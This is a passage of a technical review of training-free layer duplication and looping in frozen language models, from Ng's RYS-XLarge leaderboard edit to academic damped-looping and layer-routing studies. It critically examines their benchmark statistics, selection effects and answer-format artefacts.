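Ng describes each edit by a pair of numbers (i, j). The model runs layers 0 to j − 1, jumps back to layer i and continues to the end, so layers i to j − 1 run twice. In the earlier six-layer example, the pair (2, 4) repeats layers 2 and 3.

To count the possible pairs for a model with N layers, note that j can be anything from 1 to N, and that each j allows j different starting points, from 0 to j − 1. The total is

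```
1 + 2 + ... + N  =  N(N + 1) / 2

N = 6:     6 × 7 / 2   =     21
N = 80:   80 × 81 / 2  =  3,240
```

With the unmodified model, that makes 3,241 configurations for Qwen2-72B. Running the six leaderboard tests on all of them would have taken years, so Ng needed much quicker tests. Creative writing graded by another language model was the first attempt, and it was too slow and its scores too erratic. The final version used two sets of questions with very short answers:

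- 16 arithmetic problems, such as the cube root of 74,088,893,247, which the model had to answer at once, without working.
- 16 scenarios from EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. Each describes a social situation and asks how strongly a character feels certain emotions.

The two tasks have little in common, so an edit that helped with both had probably improved something general.

Language models often get long numbers almost right, for instance by dropping the last digit. Ng therefore gave partial credit. The scoring function pads the shorter number with zeros on the right, measures how far apart the two numbers are, and then penalises the missing digits:

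```
score = (1 − difference / larger number) × (shorter length / longer length)
```

The cube root above is 4200 to the nearest whole number. Padding turns an answer of 420 into 4200, which matches exactly, but the answer scores 0.75 because it has three digits instead of four. An answer of 4000 has the right length and scores 1 − 200/4200, or 0.95. A rough guess can therefore score higher than an answer missing only one digit. A higher maths score mostly means that the model estimates sizes better, not necessarily that it gets more answers exactly right.

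The sweep took days on two gaming graphics cards, using a compressed version of the model. Ng plotted the results as heatmaps, with the start of the repeated block on one axis, the end on the other, and colour showing the change in score. Maths scores improved for most blocks that ended before about layer 60, but fell when the model repeated its first layers or almost any of the last 20. The emotional-intelligence map was patchier. The best results came from blocks that started around layer 45 and ended around layer 55, and repeating the last ten layers made almost no difference. The pair with the best combined result on both tests was (45, 52), which runs layers 45 to 51 twice, so the model runs 87 layers in total.

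### What the edit added on the leaderboard

Ng applied this pair to calme-2.1-qwen2-72b, a version of Qwen2-72B fine-tuned by the Hugging Face user MaziyarPanahi. The published table lists each change as a percentage without saying whether the changes are relative or in percentage points, but the listed average change of 2.61 shows that they are relative. Dividing each of the six RYS-XLarge scores by one plus its change gives parent scores that average 43.61, and RYS-XLarge's average of 44.75 is 2.6 percent higher. If the changes were in points, they would average 4.87.

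| Test | What it covers | RYS-XLarge | Listed change (%) | Implied parent score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following checkable instructions | 79.96 | −2.05 | 81.63 | −1.67 |
| BBH | varied reasoning puzzles | 58.77 | +2.51 | 57.33 | +1.44 |
| MATH Lvl 5 | hard competition maths | 38.97 | +8.16 | 36.03 | +2.94 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 17.90 | +2.58 | 17.45 | +0.45 |
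| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 23.72 | +17.72 | 20.15 | +3.57 |
| MMLU-PRO | broad knowledge | 49.20 | +0.31 | 49.05 | +0.15 |
| Average | | 44.75 | +2.61 | 43.61 | +1.14 |

The repeated layers therefore added a little over one point on average, and nearly all of the gain came from MuSR and MATH. The score fell on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, a skill that depends heavily on post-training. Ng, posting on the forum Hacker News as dnhkng (2026), announced the work in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* and claimed better performance on all the leaderboard's benchmarks, which the lower IFEval score contradicts.

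A one-point gain is still remarkable for an edit with no training. Ng chose the layers using arithmetic guesses and emotion ratings, not any of the six leaderboard tests. If the block had done well on the 32 search questions only by luck, that luck would not have carried over to the leaderboard.

Other people then fine-tuned RYS-XLarge, and by early 2026 four of its descendants held the top four places on the leaderboard. The first, MaziyarPanahi's calme-2.4-rys-78b, scored 50.77, which was 6.02 points more than RYS-XLarge. According to *CalmeRys 78B Orpo v0.1* (dfurman, 2024), the next version came from training calme-2.4-rys-78b on 1,500 rows of preference data, and it led the leaderboard in October 2024. It scored 51.23. The best descendant, calme-3.2-instruct-78b, scored 52.08.

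The average rose by 8.47 points from calme-2.1 to this last model, and the untrained edit accounted for 1.14 of them. The repeated layers may also have contributed indirectly, by making the fine-tuning more effective. Ng suspects that the fine-tuning repaired the seam where the model jumps back. Testing whether the extra layers helped the fine-tuning would require giving the same fine-tuning to the 80-layer parent, and Ng reports no such comparison. Ng also came to believe that some leaderboard submissions had been trained on the test questions, which could explain high scores more generally.

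### A second search, on Qwen3.5-27B

In March 2026 Ng published a follow-up on Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model with 64 layers, to find out whether Qwen2-72B had been a fluke.

It begins with the comparison mentioned earlier, which used a fact about photosynthesis and a line of poetry about the moon, each in English and Chinese. Ng compared the sentences' vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Averaged over the layers, the similarity was 0.920 for translations of the same sentence, 0.882 for different sentences in the same language, and 0.835 for sentences that differed in both content and language.

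These differences are small because all the vectors at a given layer have a lot in common. Ng therefore subtracted the mean of the four vectors at each layer and compared what was left. In the first few layers, sentences in the same language were the most alike. In the middle layers, translations were the most alike, and different sentences in the same language had negative similarity. Ng concluded that the model actively separates content from language, but subtracting the mean itself produces negative values. If four vectors of equal length sum to zero, their six similarities must average −1/3, so when the two pairs of translations are similar, most of the other pairs must be negative. The layers where translations were the most alike roughly coincided with the layers that Ng could usefully repeat, which is better support for the idea.

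The search itself used four methods, all scored on the same 16 arithmetic problems and 16 scenarios:

- A full scan tried every single block, as before.
- A second sweep ran each layer alone two to eight times, for a total of 448 configurations.
- A beam search combined blocks. It kept the 24 best combinations found so far, added another block to each in every possible way, and measured 3,024 candidates in total.
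- A small prediction model, trained on 4,411 measured results, ranked two million further configurations. Ng then measured the top 100.

The following table shows some of the best results on these small question sets. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Repeated layers | Extra layers | Maths | Emotional intelligence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (24, 35) | 11 | +0.120 | +0.090 | +0.210 |
| (28, 34) and (43, 45) | 8 | +0.098 | +0.123 | +0.221 |
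| Four blocks combined | 31 | +0.112 | +0.128 | +0.240 |
| Layer 10, run three times | 2 | +0.077 | +0.007 | +0.085 |
| Layers 19, 43 and 51, separately | 3 | +0.033 | +0.082 | +0.115 |

Combining blocks helped less than the separate gains would suggest. Ng said on Hacker News that the beam search had included adding two copies of the same block instead of one, and that this did not help.

Ng then took about 100 of the best configurations from each method, 397 in total, and tested them on larger sets of 120 arithmetic problems and 139 emotional scenarios. Four configurations formed the efficiency frontier, meaning no other configuration was both smaller and better.

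| Repeated layers | Extra layers | Maths | Emotional intelligence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (33, 34) | 1 | +0.018 | +0.095 | +0.112 |
| (31, 34) | 3 | +0.021 | +0.097 | +0.118 |
| (30, 35) | 5 | +0.028 | +0.098 | +0.126 |
| (26, 34) | 8 | +0.028 | +0.101 | +0.129 |

All four are single blocks near the middle of the model. None of the elaborate combinations made the list.

### The best of thousands of noisy scores

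The gains on the larger sets are much smaller than the best gains on the small ones, as we would expect when the winner is picked from thousands of candidates. Suppose that none of 3,240 edits had any real effect, and that luck with the questions shifted each score with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of 3,240 independent random draws is typically about three and a half standard deviations above the mean, so the best edit would appear to gain about 0.1.

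The errors in these searches are not independent, because every edit is tested on the same 32 questions and neighbouring blocks differ by only one layer. This lowers the expected maximum, but it also means that chance can produce a pattern. If one block happens to suit the questions, its neighbours probably do too, and together they form a coloured patch on the heatmap. Only new questions can expose this luck, because it comes from the choice of questions. Running the same test again doesn't help. In Austin's Nerdy Things' *One Layer, +12%*, a scan of the smaller Qwen3-4B with the same questions, five runs on one input gave identical answers because the model always picked its most likely token.

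Ng's larger sets give a rough estimate of how much of the gain was luck. The configuration (26, 34) must have had the highest sum of all 397, since any larger edit with a better score would also be on the frontier. The combination of four blocks had gained 0.240 on the small sets, but it therefore gained at most 0.129 on the larger ones, a drop of at least 46 percent. The gain from the block (24, 35) fell by at least 39 percent.

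Most of the loss was in maths. The best single block had gained 0.120 on 16 problems, while no configuration on the frontier gained more than 0.028 on 120. This may be partly because half of the larger set consists of square roots, which are easier than the cube roots the small set leaned towards and so leave less room for improvement. The unmodified model also scored 0.876 on the small set, so a gain of 0.120 took the edited model to 0.996, too close to the maximum of 1 for the test to distinguish a good edit from a better one.

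The emotional-intelligence gains were about 0.1 on both sets. The edit seems to have a real effect on Qwen3.5-27B, though it improves arithmetic only modestly.

### Do the middle layers form indivisible circuits?

Ng's bold conclusion from these experiments is that training organises the middle layers into circuits, runs of several layers that carry out one operation and work only as a whole. On this view, layers 45 to 51 of Qwen2-72B form one such circuit. Repeating all seven would let the model carry out the whole operation a second time, while repeating just one would achieve nothing.

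Some evidence supported this. In Qwen2-72B, repeating a single middle layer almost always made the model worse, and the few improvements were within the noise. A scan of another model, GLM-4.7, showed what looked like sharp boundaries. When the repeated block began at layer 35, maths scores rose only for end points from about 43 to 46. They collapsed beyond that, perhaps because the block had begun to include part of the next circuit. Repeating the same region had no effect on emotional intelligence scores.

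The Qwen3.5-27B results fit this badly. Repeating layer 33 alone gave 94 percent of the emotional-intelligence gain of the best eight-layer block, and 64 percent of its maths gain. Ng, posting as dnhkng, had written on Hacker News that "single-layer duplication does nothing" and that only blocks of about seven layers work. Ng presents the later result as what the circuit hypothesis predicts, with a small core around layers 30 to 34 and diminishing returns beyond it. But if the hypothesis is compatible with both the earlier claim and the later result, it rules out very little.

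The result for layer 33 is puzzling. In the earlier sweep of single layers, no repeat raised the score on the 16 emotional scenarios by more than 0.013. On the larger set, repeating layer 33 once raised it by 0.095, about as much as repeating three, five or eight layers. The 16 scenarios may have been unrepresentative. Or the unmodified model may have lost points on the larger set for some simple reason, such as the format of its answers, that almost any repeat in this region fixes. Comparing the model's replies before and after the edit would show which explanation is right.

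Results from the smaller Qwen3-4B also contradict the strong version of the claim. Austin's Nerdy Things tested all 667 configurations of this 36-layer model and found that 14 of 35 single-layer repeats beat the baseline. Running layer 21 twice raised the combined score from 1.054 to 1.179, or 11.9 percent. The best configuration, (14, 36), repeated the 22 layers from layer 14 to the end and raised the score by 14.0 percent. Austin's Nerdy Things suggests that layers are less specialised in small models, so a single layer can be useful by itself. That could be right, but each score again rests on 16 problems and 16 scenarios, and the best configuration also repeated the final layers, which supposedly only convert the result back into words.

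*RYS Layer Duplication*, a guide based on work with a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.6-27B, reports that the best block on Ng's two larger question sets was (15, 20), with (31, 34) close behind. The block (30, 35), which had done better in a different model line, was not the best here. If pretraining creates fixed circuits, one would expect the best block to stay in place after fine-tuning. Either fine-tuning moves the useful region, or several blocks are about equally good and small differences decide their order.

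Even the focus on middle layers is open to question. *Layer Duplication in LLMs* (Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar, 2025) reports that duplicating the attention parts of the first layers once or twice often improves performance substantially, with or without fine-tuning. The paper's method copies only attention, not the MLPs, so the result doesn't directly contradict Ng's heatmaps, in which repeating the first layers in full did harm. It suggests that the harm may come from repeating the MLPs.

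A looser version of the hypothesis is still consistent with these results. In the Hacker News discussion of *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*, the user taliesinb argued that a model probably contains many overlapping circuits of different lengths. Duplicating any block would repeat some circuits in full and others only in part, and the edit would help when the gains outweigh the damage. This explains how repeating either a single layer or a long block can help, and why an edit can improve one skill and harm another. Another user, 4bpp, conjectured that repetition can only break things, and that it helps when it disrupts something that was limiting the model, such as a refusal mechanism.

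### Replications on other models

The most striking replication is in the post that prompted these replies. Its author ran layers 12 to 14 of the coding model Devstral-24B twice and tested the result on 50 questions per benchmark.

| Test | Before | After | Correct answers (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction, from BBH | 0.22 | 0.76 | 11 → 38 |
| GSM8K, strict scoring | 0.48 | 0.64 | 24 → 32 |
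| MBPP, short programs | 0.72 | 0.78 | 36 → 39 |

The gain of 27 correct answers on logical deduction is too large to be chance, even with only 50 questions. The gain of eight on GSM8K is weaker evidence, at about 1.6 standard errors, and the gain of three on MBPP could easily be chance.

The low starting score needs explaining. Logical deduction is a multiple-choice test with three, five or seven options, depending on the version, so guessing would score around 0.22. It would be strange if a model that can write working programs could not put a few objects in order. It may have reasoned correctly but given its answers in a form that the scoring program could not parse. Strict scoring on GSM8K has the same weakness, because it accepts only answers in a set format. The extra layers could then have changed how the model presents its answers more than how it reasons. Reading the original 50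 replies would show whether the answer format was the problem.

The same author repeated layers 7 to 9 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and reported a rise from 76 to 94 percent on a separate set of reasoning questions. *RYS on small language models* applied a similar procedure to four sizes of Qwen3, using a search tool by the hobbyist alainnothere.

| Model | Layers | Repeated block | Configurations tried | Maths | Emotional intelligence | Reasoning |
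|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 → 31 | 10–13 | not stated | +6.3% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 → 31 | 7–10 | 51 | +9.1% | +0.94 | −6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 → 39 | 16–19 | 117 | +6.7% | −1.17 | +23.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 → 72 | 20–28 | 63 | +4.5% | +0.04 | +18% |

The block ranges leave out their last number, as in Ng's notation. The 32B model therefore repeats eight layers, although the description mentions nine.

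*RYS on small language models* gives the number of questions only in its data files, but the reasoning scores suggest a 17-question test. Changes of −6, +23.5 and +18 percent match differences of one, four and three questions out of 17, which are 5.9, 23.5 and 17.6 percent. The result for Qwen2.5-Coder fits too, because 13 and 16 correct answers out of 17 are 76 and 94 percent. If this guess is right, the largest reasoning gain in the family comes from four questions, for a block selected from 117 candidates. Of the 63 configurations of the 32B model, only the chosen one improved all three scores. With so many attempts and so few questions, that could easily happen by chance.

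The results also show no clear trend with model size. The maths gain was largest at 1.7B and smallest at 32B, and the best block starts between a quarter and just under half of the way through the model. The losses at 1.7B and 8B are consistent with Ng's earlier finding that no single block in small models helped with every kind of task.

### A token limit and a lost habit

A test on Qwen3.5-9B shows how easily a change of format can be mistaken for better reasoning. This model normally writes its reasoning between two special tags before it answers. When a hobbyist repeated its first four layers, its scores on small sets of test questions rose from 7 to 79 percent for writing code, from 54 to 96 percent for resisting false premises, and from 29 to 88 percent for reasoning.

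The test limited each reply to between 512 and 1,024 tokens. The original model often used more than 500 tokens on reasoning and ran out before it reached an answer, and the scoring program counted the empty reply as wrong. The edited model skipped the reasoning and answered directly in 50 to 200 tokens. Most of the difference in scores therefore came from whether each model could finish within the limit.

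The hobbyist then raised the limit to 4,096 tokens for both models:

| Repeated layers | Code (%) | Resisting false premises (%) | Reasoning (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 40 | 100 | 73.3 |
| 0 to 3 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 80.0 |
| 4 to 7 | 80 | 60 | 80 | 73.3 |
| 8 to 11 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 40.0 |
| 12 to 15 | 0 | 60 | 80 | 46.7 |
| 16 to 19 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 46.7 |
| 20 to 23 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 73.3 |

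All the category scores are multiples of 20, which suggests that each category had five questions. The remaining advantage of 6.7 points would then come from one answer out of 15. On ten further questions about programming and invented facts, the original and edited models got the same ones right and made the same mistakes. Repeating the middle layers, where reasoning happens according to Ng's theory, eliminated the ability to write code.

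Qwen3.5-9B uses two kinds of attention in a repeating pattern, three layers of one kind followed by one of the other. Every attempt to copy three layers crashed because the software expected a certain kind of layer at each position. The hobbyist also concluded that models like this one tolerate only blocks of four layers. However, *RYS Layer Duplication* describes copying five layers of Qwen3.6-27B, which also mixes two kinds of attention, after moving the label for each layer's type along with its weights. An earlier build without the correct labels loaded normally and then repeated itself endlessly. Such failures don't show how much repetition a model can tolerate, but they would look like bad scores in an automatic sweep.

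The only robust effect in the corrected Qwen3.5-9B test was that the edited model stopped using its thinking tags. Post-training had taught it to reason before answering, and repeating layers disrupted this behavior without changing any weights. Models also learn to refuse harmful requests in post-training, so repeating layers could accidentally weaken or strengthen refusals too. None of the experiments on RYS-XLarge, its successors or the replications measured refusal rates, over-refusal or harmful compliance.

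## Controlled tests of running a frozen model's layers twice

Ng and the people who copied the method judged most of their edits on a few dozen questions. In 2026 several academic groups tested the same kind of edit on much larger benchmarks. They kept the models frozen, changing no weights, and mostly found that sending a vector through the same layers again makes a model worse. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Training-Free Looped Transformers* that extra passes can help if each one changes the vector by only a fraction of the usual amount. Their argument, which comes from the numerical solution of differential equations, explains well why plain repetition makes a model worse, but less well why smaller changes help.

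### A block of layers as one Euler step

Let g(x) be the vector that comes out of a block of layers when x goes in, and let F(x) = g(x) − x be everything the block added. Then

```
g(x) = x + F(x)
```

This has the form of a step in Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically. If x changes at the rate F(x), Euler's method estimates its value after a time h as x + h · F(x), using the rate at the start for the whole step. A normal pass through the block is therefore one Euler step with h = 1.

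Naive looping feeds the block's output straight back into the block. K passes make K steps of length 1, so the vector ends up near time K, although the layers after the block learned to work with vectors from time 1. Chen and colleagues keep the total time at 1 and divide it into K shorter steps:

```
x(k+1) = x(k) + (1/K) · F(x(k))
       = (1 − 1/K) · x(k) + (1/K) · g(x(k))
```

Here k counts passes through the block. This is damped looping. A single number can stand in for the vector to show the difference. Take a block that multiplies its input by 1.5, a starting value of 1 and two passes:

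```
one pass    1.5 × 1                           =  1.5
naive       1.5 × 1.5                         =  2.25
damped      ½ × 1     +  ½ × (1.5 × 1)        =  1.25
            ½ × 1.25  +  ½ × (1.5 × 1.25)     =  1.5625
```

Naive looping gives an output 50% higher than normal, while damped looping stays close to the normal output. Damped looping approaches the equation's exact solution at time 1, e^0.5 (about 1.649), as K grows. Four passes give 1.602.

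Chen and colleagues justify the method on the grounds that more steps approximate the true endpoint better. But training fitted the later layers to the output of a single pass, which is 1.5 in the example, and never involved the true endpoint. Measured against that single-pass output, the error is zero with one pass and grows with every refinement, up to about 0.149.

The paper's own experiments support this objection. In a toy network with three looped layers, the error was 0.015 without looping. Naive looping raised it to 2.88 with two passes and 335 with eight. Damped looping raised it less, to 0.36 and 1.04, but its finer solution was still worse than the crude one the network had learned to use.

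If accuracy were what helped, more accurate solvers such as midpoint, Heun and fourth-order Runge–Kutta should beat small Euler steps. On Qwen3-1.7B, all three scored 0.65 to 0.92 points lower than damped looping, slightly below the model with no loop. Chen and colleagues conclude that the looped block does not behave like a smooth equation. One of their recipes also averages the damped result with the ordinary single-pass output, which gives 1.531 in the example and moves the vector back towards the kind of input the later layers were trained on.

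A simpler explanation fits these results better, which is that damping keeps the change small in two places. The block's second input stays closer to its first (1.25 instead of 1.5 in the example), and the later layers receive something close to their usual input. The equation is useful for describing the overshoot, but it gives no reason to expect an improvement over one pass.

### What damped looping gained

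Chen and colleagues tested models from the Qwen3, Qwen1.5-MoE, Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight lines, and they count these models as seven families. The models have 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters. Of 45 combinations of model and benchmark, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points, 12 stayed within 0.3 points of the original and six got worse.

The largest gain was on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 57.14 to 59.79 percent (2.64 points before rounding). The benchmark has about 12,000 questions, so the gain is more than 300 correct answers, far too many to attribute to luck with the questions. The same model gained 2.01 points on GPQA, but that is only nine more correct answers out of 448 questions.

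The number of layers in the loop greatly affected the results. This table shows the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B base model's average score on 16 tasks with two damped passes through blocks of different sizes.

| Layers in the loop | Change in average score (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18 |
| 2 | +0.06 |
| 3 | +0.21 |
| 4 | +0.55 |
| 6 | −0.82 |
| 12 | −0.63 |
| 28 (all) | −27.73 |

Looping four layers worked best, looping six did harm, and looping the whole model destroyed it. dnhkng had also found that repeating too many layers does harm. The seven-layer block in Qwen2-72B made up 9 percent of the model's depth, compared with 14 percent for the four-layer block. In seven of nine models, the best block was centred between 45 and 60 percent of the way through the layers.

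The paper says repeatedly that one fixed recipe produced these results, with no tuning for individual tests. But its appendix describes a search over block position, block size, number of passes, looping formula and cache setting, and the winning settings differ from test to test. The search covered about 720 combinations of test and setting, an average of 16 settings for each reported result.

The cache setting alone considerably changes the headline gain on MMLU-Pro. After looping, the program sends one more vector through the block to store keys and values for later tokens to use. If it sends the vector as it was before the loop, the looped layers store what the unmodified model would have stored, and the score rises by 2.64 points. If it sends the looped vector, the score rises by only 1.00. If it stores nothing for these layers, the score drops by 8.86 points. Both settings that raise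 the score store one set of keys and values per layer, so the loop needs no extra cache memory, unlike Ng's repeats. Running four layers three times for every generated token slowed the 4B model by about 22 percent.

Chen and colleagues guarded against one kind of overfitting by screening settings on the 16 tasks and then rechecking the best ones on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions. Two settings that had improved scores on the 16 tasks lowered them on MMLU. The one in Qwen3-0.6B gained 1.33 points on the 16 tasks but lost 1.21 on MMLU, and the one in Qwen3-1.7B gained 0.92 and lost 1.38.

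The cleanest result comes from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, for which the block, layers 22 to 24, was fixed before any scoring. The model gained 1.14 points on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and between 0.2 and 0.8 on most of the other listed tests. This summary is somewhat flattering. A fuller list in the appendix includes a loss of 1.51 points on the harder GPQA subset, and that list omits the tests on which neither of two looping formulas helped. Without tuning, damped looping probably adds well under one point.

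Looping layers also hurt two small models. Four naive passes through four layers of Qwen3-0.6B cut its average score by 10.21 points and raised its perplexity on a word-prediction test from about 13 to 1,054. Llama 3.2 1B lost 0.63 points on MMLU and 1.36 on MMLU-Pro even after tuning. Chen and colleagues suggest that models this small lack the redundant middle layers that looping relies on.

### Why mixture-of-experts models are harder to loop

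There are two ways to repeat a block of layers 2, 3 and 4:

```
block-mode   2 → 3 → 4 → 2 → 3 → 4
layer-mode   2 → 2 → 3 → 3 → 4 → 4
```

Block-mode and layer-mode work about equally well in ordinary models. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small gate in each layer uses the token's vector to choose which MLPs (the experts) process it. In block-mode, layers 3 and 4 alter the vector before it returns to layer 2. Layer 2's gate may then choose different experts, so that the second pass runs a partly different function instead of refining the result of the first. Layer-mode sends the vector back through the same layer before any other layer changes it, and Chen and colleagues say their version keeps the same experts for every pass.

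On the Moonlight model, switching from block-mode to layer-mode turned losses into gains on four of five tests. The change in score on GPQA, for instance, went from −2.00 to +0.90, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from −1.45 to +0.51. On Qwen1.5-MoE, layer-mode was better on three tests but turned a gain of 1.00 into a loss of 1.40 on a fourth. According to the table's caption, block-mode made three passes and layer-mode two, so the number of passes may account for some of the difference.

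The explanation is plausible, but the claim that these models need layer-mode is too strong. In the paper's list of best settings, all the main gains on Qwen1.5-MoE came from block-mode, including 2.30 points on ARC-Challenge. In the paper's comparison of the two modes, block-mode gained only 0.17 points on that test with the same layers and number of passes, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The result from Qwen3-30B-A3B, also a mixture of experts, came from block-mode too.

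### Averaging, early layers and fish

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) had reached a similar conclusion three months earlier by a different method, in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*. They first ran every possible block of Gemma 2 2B three times without damping, and tested each version on WinoGrande, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns. Every version scored worse than the original model, and some scored close to chance. This is the strongest evidence against plain repetition, because it rules out the possibility that some untested block would help, at least with three passes in this model.

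Their remedy was to average the looped vectors with the one from the normal pass. They picked each model's best block on WinoGrande and kept it for the five other benchmarks. In 14 comparisons across two Gemma models and Llama 3 8B, plain averaging raised nine scores, lowered four and left one unchanged. Most of the gains were smaller than the margin of error. Gemma 2 2B, for example, rose from 25.02 to 26.00 on grade-school maths, with a margin of error of about 1.2 either way. Llama 3 8B gained in one of its four comparisons and lost in three.

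Lys and colleagues also replaced the loop's contribution with random noise of the same size. The noise generally did slightly worse than the loop and often worse than the unmodified model. The direction in which the repeated layers push the vector therefore seems to carry some useful information, since a small disturbance is not enough by itself.

Eyal and colleagues saw gains mainly in a different part of the model, the early layers. They repeated one attention layer at a time in four Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 1 billion parameters, and scored them on ten reasoning tasks. Repeating a layer from the first tenth of the layers raised scores by 8.8 percent on average. Repeating middle layers gave mixed results, and repeating late layers mostly lowered scores.

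These are relative gains on low scores, and some of the tasks have very few questions. When picking the odd word out of a list, Pythia 160M improved from 0.25 to 0.34, a relative gain of 36 percent but only about eight more correct answers out of 86. Model size may explain part of the disagreement about position, because Chen and colleagues also found that the best block to repeat is closer to the input in models below one billion parameters. But Eyal and colleagues also report a 6.8 percent gain from repeating the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, so size does not explain all of it.

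They then kept the original layers frozen and trained a small module to set how much of the repeated layer's output to use. The module learned to use nearly all of the output for early layers and much less for later ones. With it, no repeat did harm. A learned mixing weight serves the same purpose as a fixed 1/K, but it can also switch the repeat off.

Plain repetition did work in a vision model. Rost (2026), in *Inference-Path Optimization via Circuit Duplication in Frozen Visual Transformers*, applied Ng's procedure directly to DINOv3, a 12-layer image model, to identify 20 kinds of sea creature. Rost tried all 66 blocks of two or more layers, chose the best on one set of photographs and scored it on another. With all the available labels, repeating one block raised macro F1 (an average score that counts each species equally and penalises both misses and false alarms) from 0.832 to 0.855.

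Choosing a separate block to repeat for each species gave 0.875. That version also used the best classifier for each species, which alone raises the normal model's score to 0.847, so the repeats account for 2.8 points of the 4.3-point gain.

Rost used separate data for selection and testing, which makes this better evidence than most of the hobbyist results. However, it does not carry over directly to language models, because Rost fitted new classifiers to each modified model's output vectors. A language model has to use its existing output head, which was trained on unmodified vectors.

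### A different path for every question

Each of these methods uses the same path through the layers for every input. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, searched for a separate path for each question. They started from the normal order of layers and tried edits that skip or repeat up to four layers at a time. They ran each edited model on the question and gave it a point for a correct answer, minus a penalty for long paths. Edits that scored well became starting points for further edits.

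Llama 3 8B Instruct rose from 69.0 to 98.2 percent on ARC-Challenge, and the 3B base model rose from 20.8 to 98.2 percent, but the search used the correct answer to each question. A question counted as solved if any of the paths produced the right answer, and identifying that path required the answer key.

ARC questions usually have four options, so fourteen random guesses at one would include the right answer 98.2 percent of the time (1 − 0.75^14). On the easier ARC set, all six models reached exactly 95.8 percent, although their normal scores ranged from 24.8 to 76.0 percent. The search evidently measures how many different answers rearranged layers can produce at least as much as how well they reason.

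Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tried to choose paths without knowing the correct answer in a follow-up with nearly the same title, *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*. They ran the search on training questions and used the successful paths to train a router, a small network that predicts a path for each new question. With one attempt per question, the router raised Llama 3.2 3B's average score on maths problems from about 33 to 35 percent. With five attempts, it reached 51.2 percent, compared with 43.8 percent for five ordinary sampled answers, but scoring the best of five again requires the answer key.

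| How the path was chosen | Did the choice use the answer to the question being scored? |
|---|---|
| Separate search for each question | Yes |
| Router, first choice | No, only answers to training questions |
| Router, best of five | Yes, to pick the winner |
| One fixed path for all questions | No, only answers to other questions |

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) repeated this work on six models in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*. They confirmed that the search finds a successful path for most questions. On the easiest maths problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 48.2 to 88.5 percent. They call this an upper bound because the search has access to the correct answer.

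Westerhoff and colleagues found that, with the original prompt, the router helped only two models. Both often gave answers in the wrong format, and the router helped by correcting the format. A single fixed path, chosen on separate validation questions and used for all questions, did this better. When they used a prompt that prevented the format problem, together with their own search and data, the router's first choice was the normal order of layers in all 90 combinations of model, difficulty and search run. They could not reproduce the reported gain on Llama 3.2 3B, which had no format problem, and they have no explanation for it.

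The paths that corrected wrong answers were about 1.5 times as likely to correct an answer close to the right one as a distant one, which suggests small adjustments more than new reasoning. When Westerhoff and colleagues shuffled the options on multiple-choice questions, these paths did worse than the unmodified model. Many had only made the model more likely to choose a certain letter. A router trained on these questions proposed five paths, three of which gave the same letter nearly every time.

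Routing would also complicate tests of refusal. If two wordings of the same harmful request take different paths, a refusal rate measured on the normal path is weak evidence of how often the routed model refuses, and testers would have to sample many wordings to find the paths on which the model fails to refuse. Li and colleagues recommend safety evaluation before anyone uses a routed model where mistakes have serious consequences, but they tested theirs on maths and knowledge questions.

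### Why plain repetition helped Ng's models

Ng's repeats use no damping, so based on the academic results they should have made the model worse. But RYS-XLarge gained a little over one point on a public leaderboard. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways, each of which could explain part of the conflict.

The number of passes is the easiest difference to overlook. Ng ran each block twice, Lys and colleagues ran it three times, and Chen and colleagues ran it four times in their main comparison. These are very different tests: in the scalar example, two, three and four naive passes give 2.25, 3.38 and 5.06. One table in Chen and colleagues lists a gain of 0.51 points for two naive passes in Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 0.55 for damped passes. If that 0.51 is right, much of the conflict disappears. But it may be an error, because elsewhere the paper gives 0.51 for the damped version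 and reports that naive looping gets steadily worse with more passes.

Model size probably matters too. In the Euler picture, the overshoot depends on how much the block adds relative to the vector it receives. If a block multiplies its input by 1.05 instead of 1.5, two naive passes give 1.1025, an excess of only 5 percent. Seven layers out of 80 may well add that little, especially in the middle of the stack, where Csordás and colleagues found that updates in a 70B model become relatively small. No academic test described here used a language model larger than 32 billion parameters.

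Ng also searched thousands of blocks, while the naive runs of Chen and colleagues used a few preset ones. Prompted by Ng's account, Westerhoff and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on part of MMLU-Pro with each block in turn repeated once. Many of the repeats that crossed layer 6 ruined the model, but repeating layers 18 to 22 helped. Searching can't fully explain the difference, because the search of Gemma 2 2B found no improvement.

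The academic benchmarks also lean more towards multiple-choice knowledge questions, where RYS-XLarge gained little. A change in the form of the answers, like the one in Qwen3.5-9B, could also help on some kinds of test but not others.

Finally, people publish the layer repeats that worked. This selection explains many of the small hobbyist gains, but not all of RYS-XLarge's, because Ng chose which layers to repeat using questions unrelated to the leaderboard.

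Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by testing a small and a large model from the same family, such as Qwen2 at 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. They would run every block two, three and four times, with and without damping, using half of a large question set to choose blocks and the other half to score them.

| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Two naive passes help, four do harm | number of passes |
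| The same relative depth helps only in the large model | model size |
| The average block does harm, but the chosen one helps on new questions | searching for the right block |
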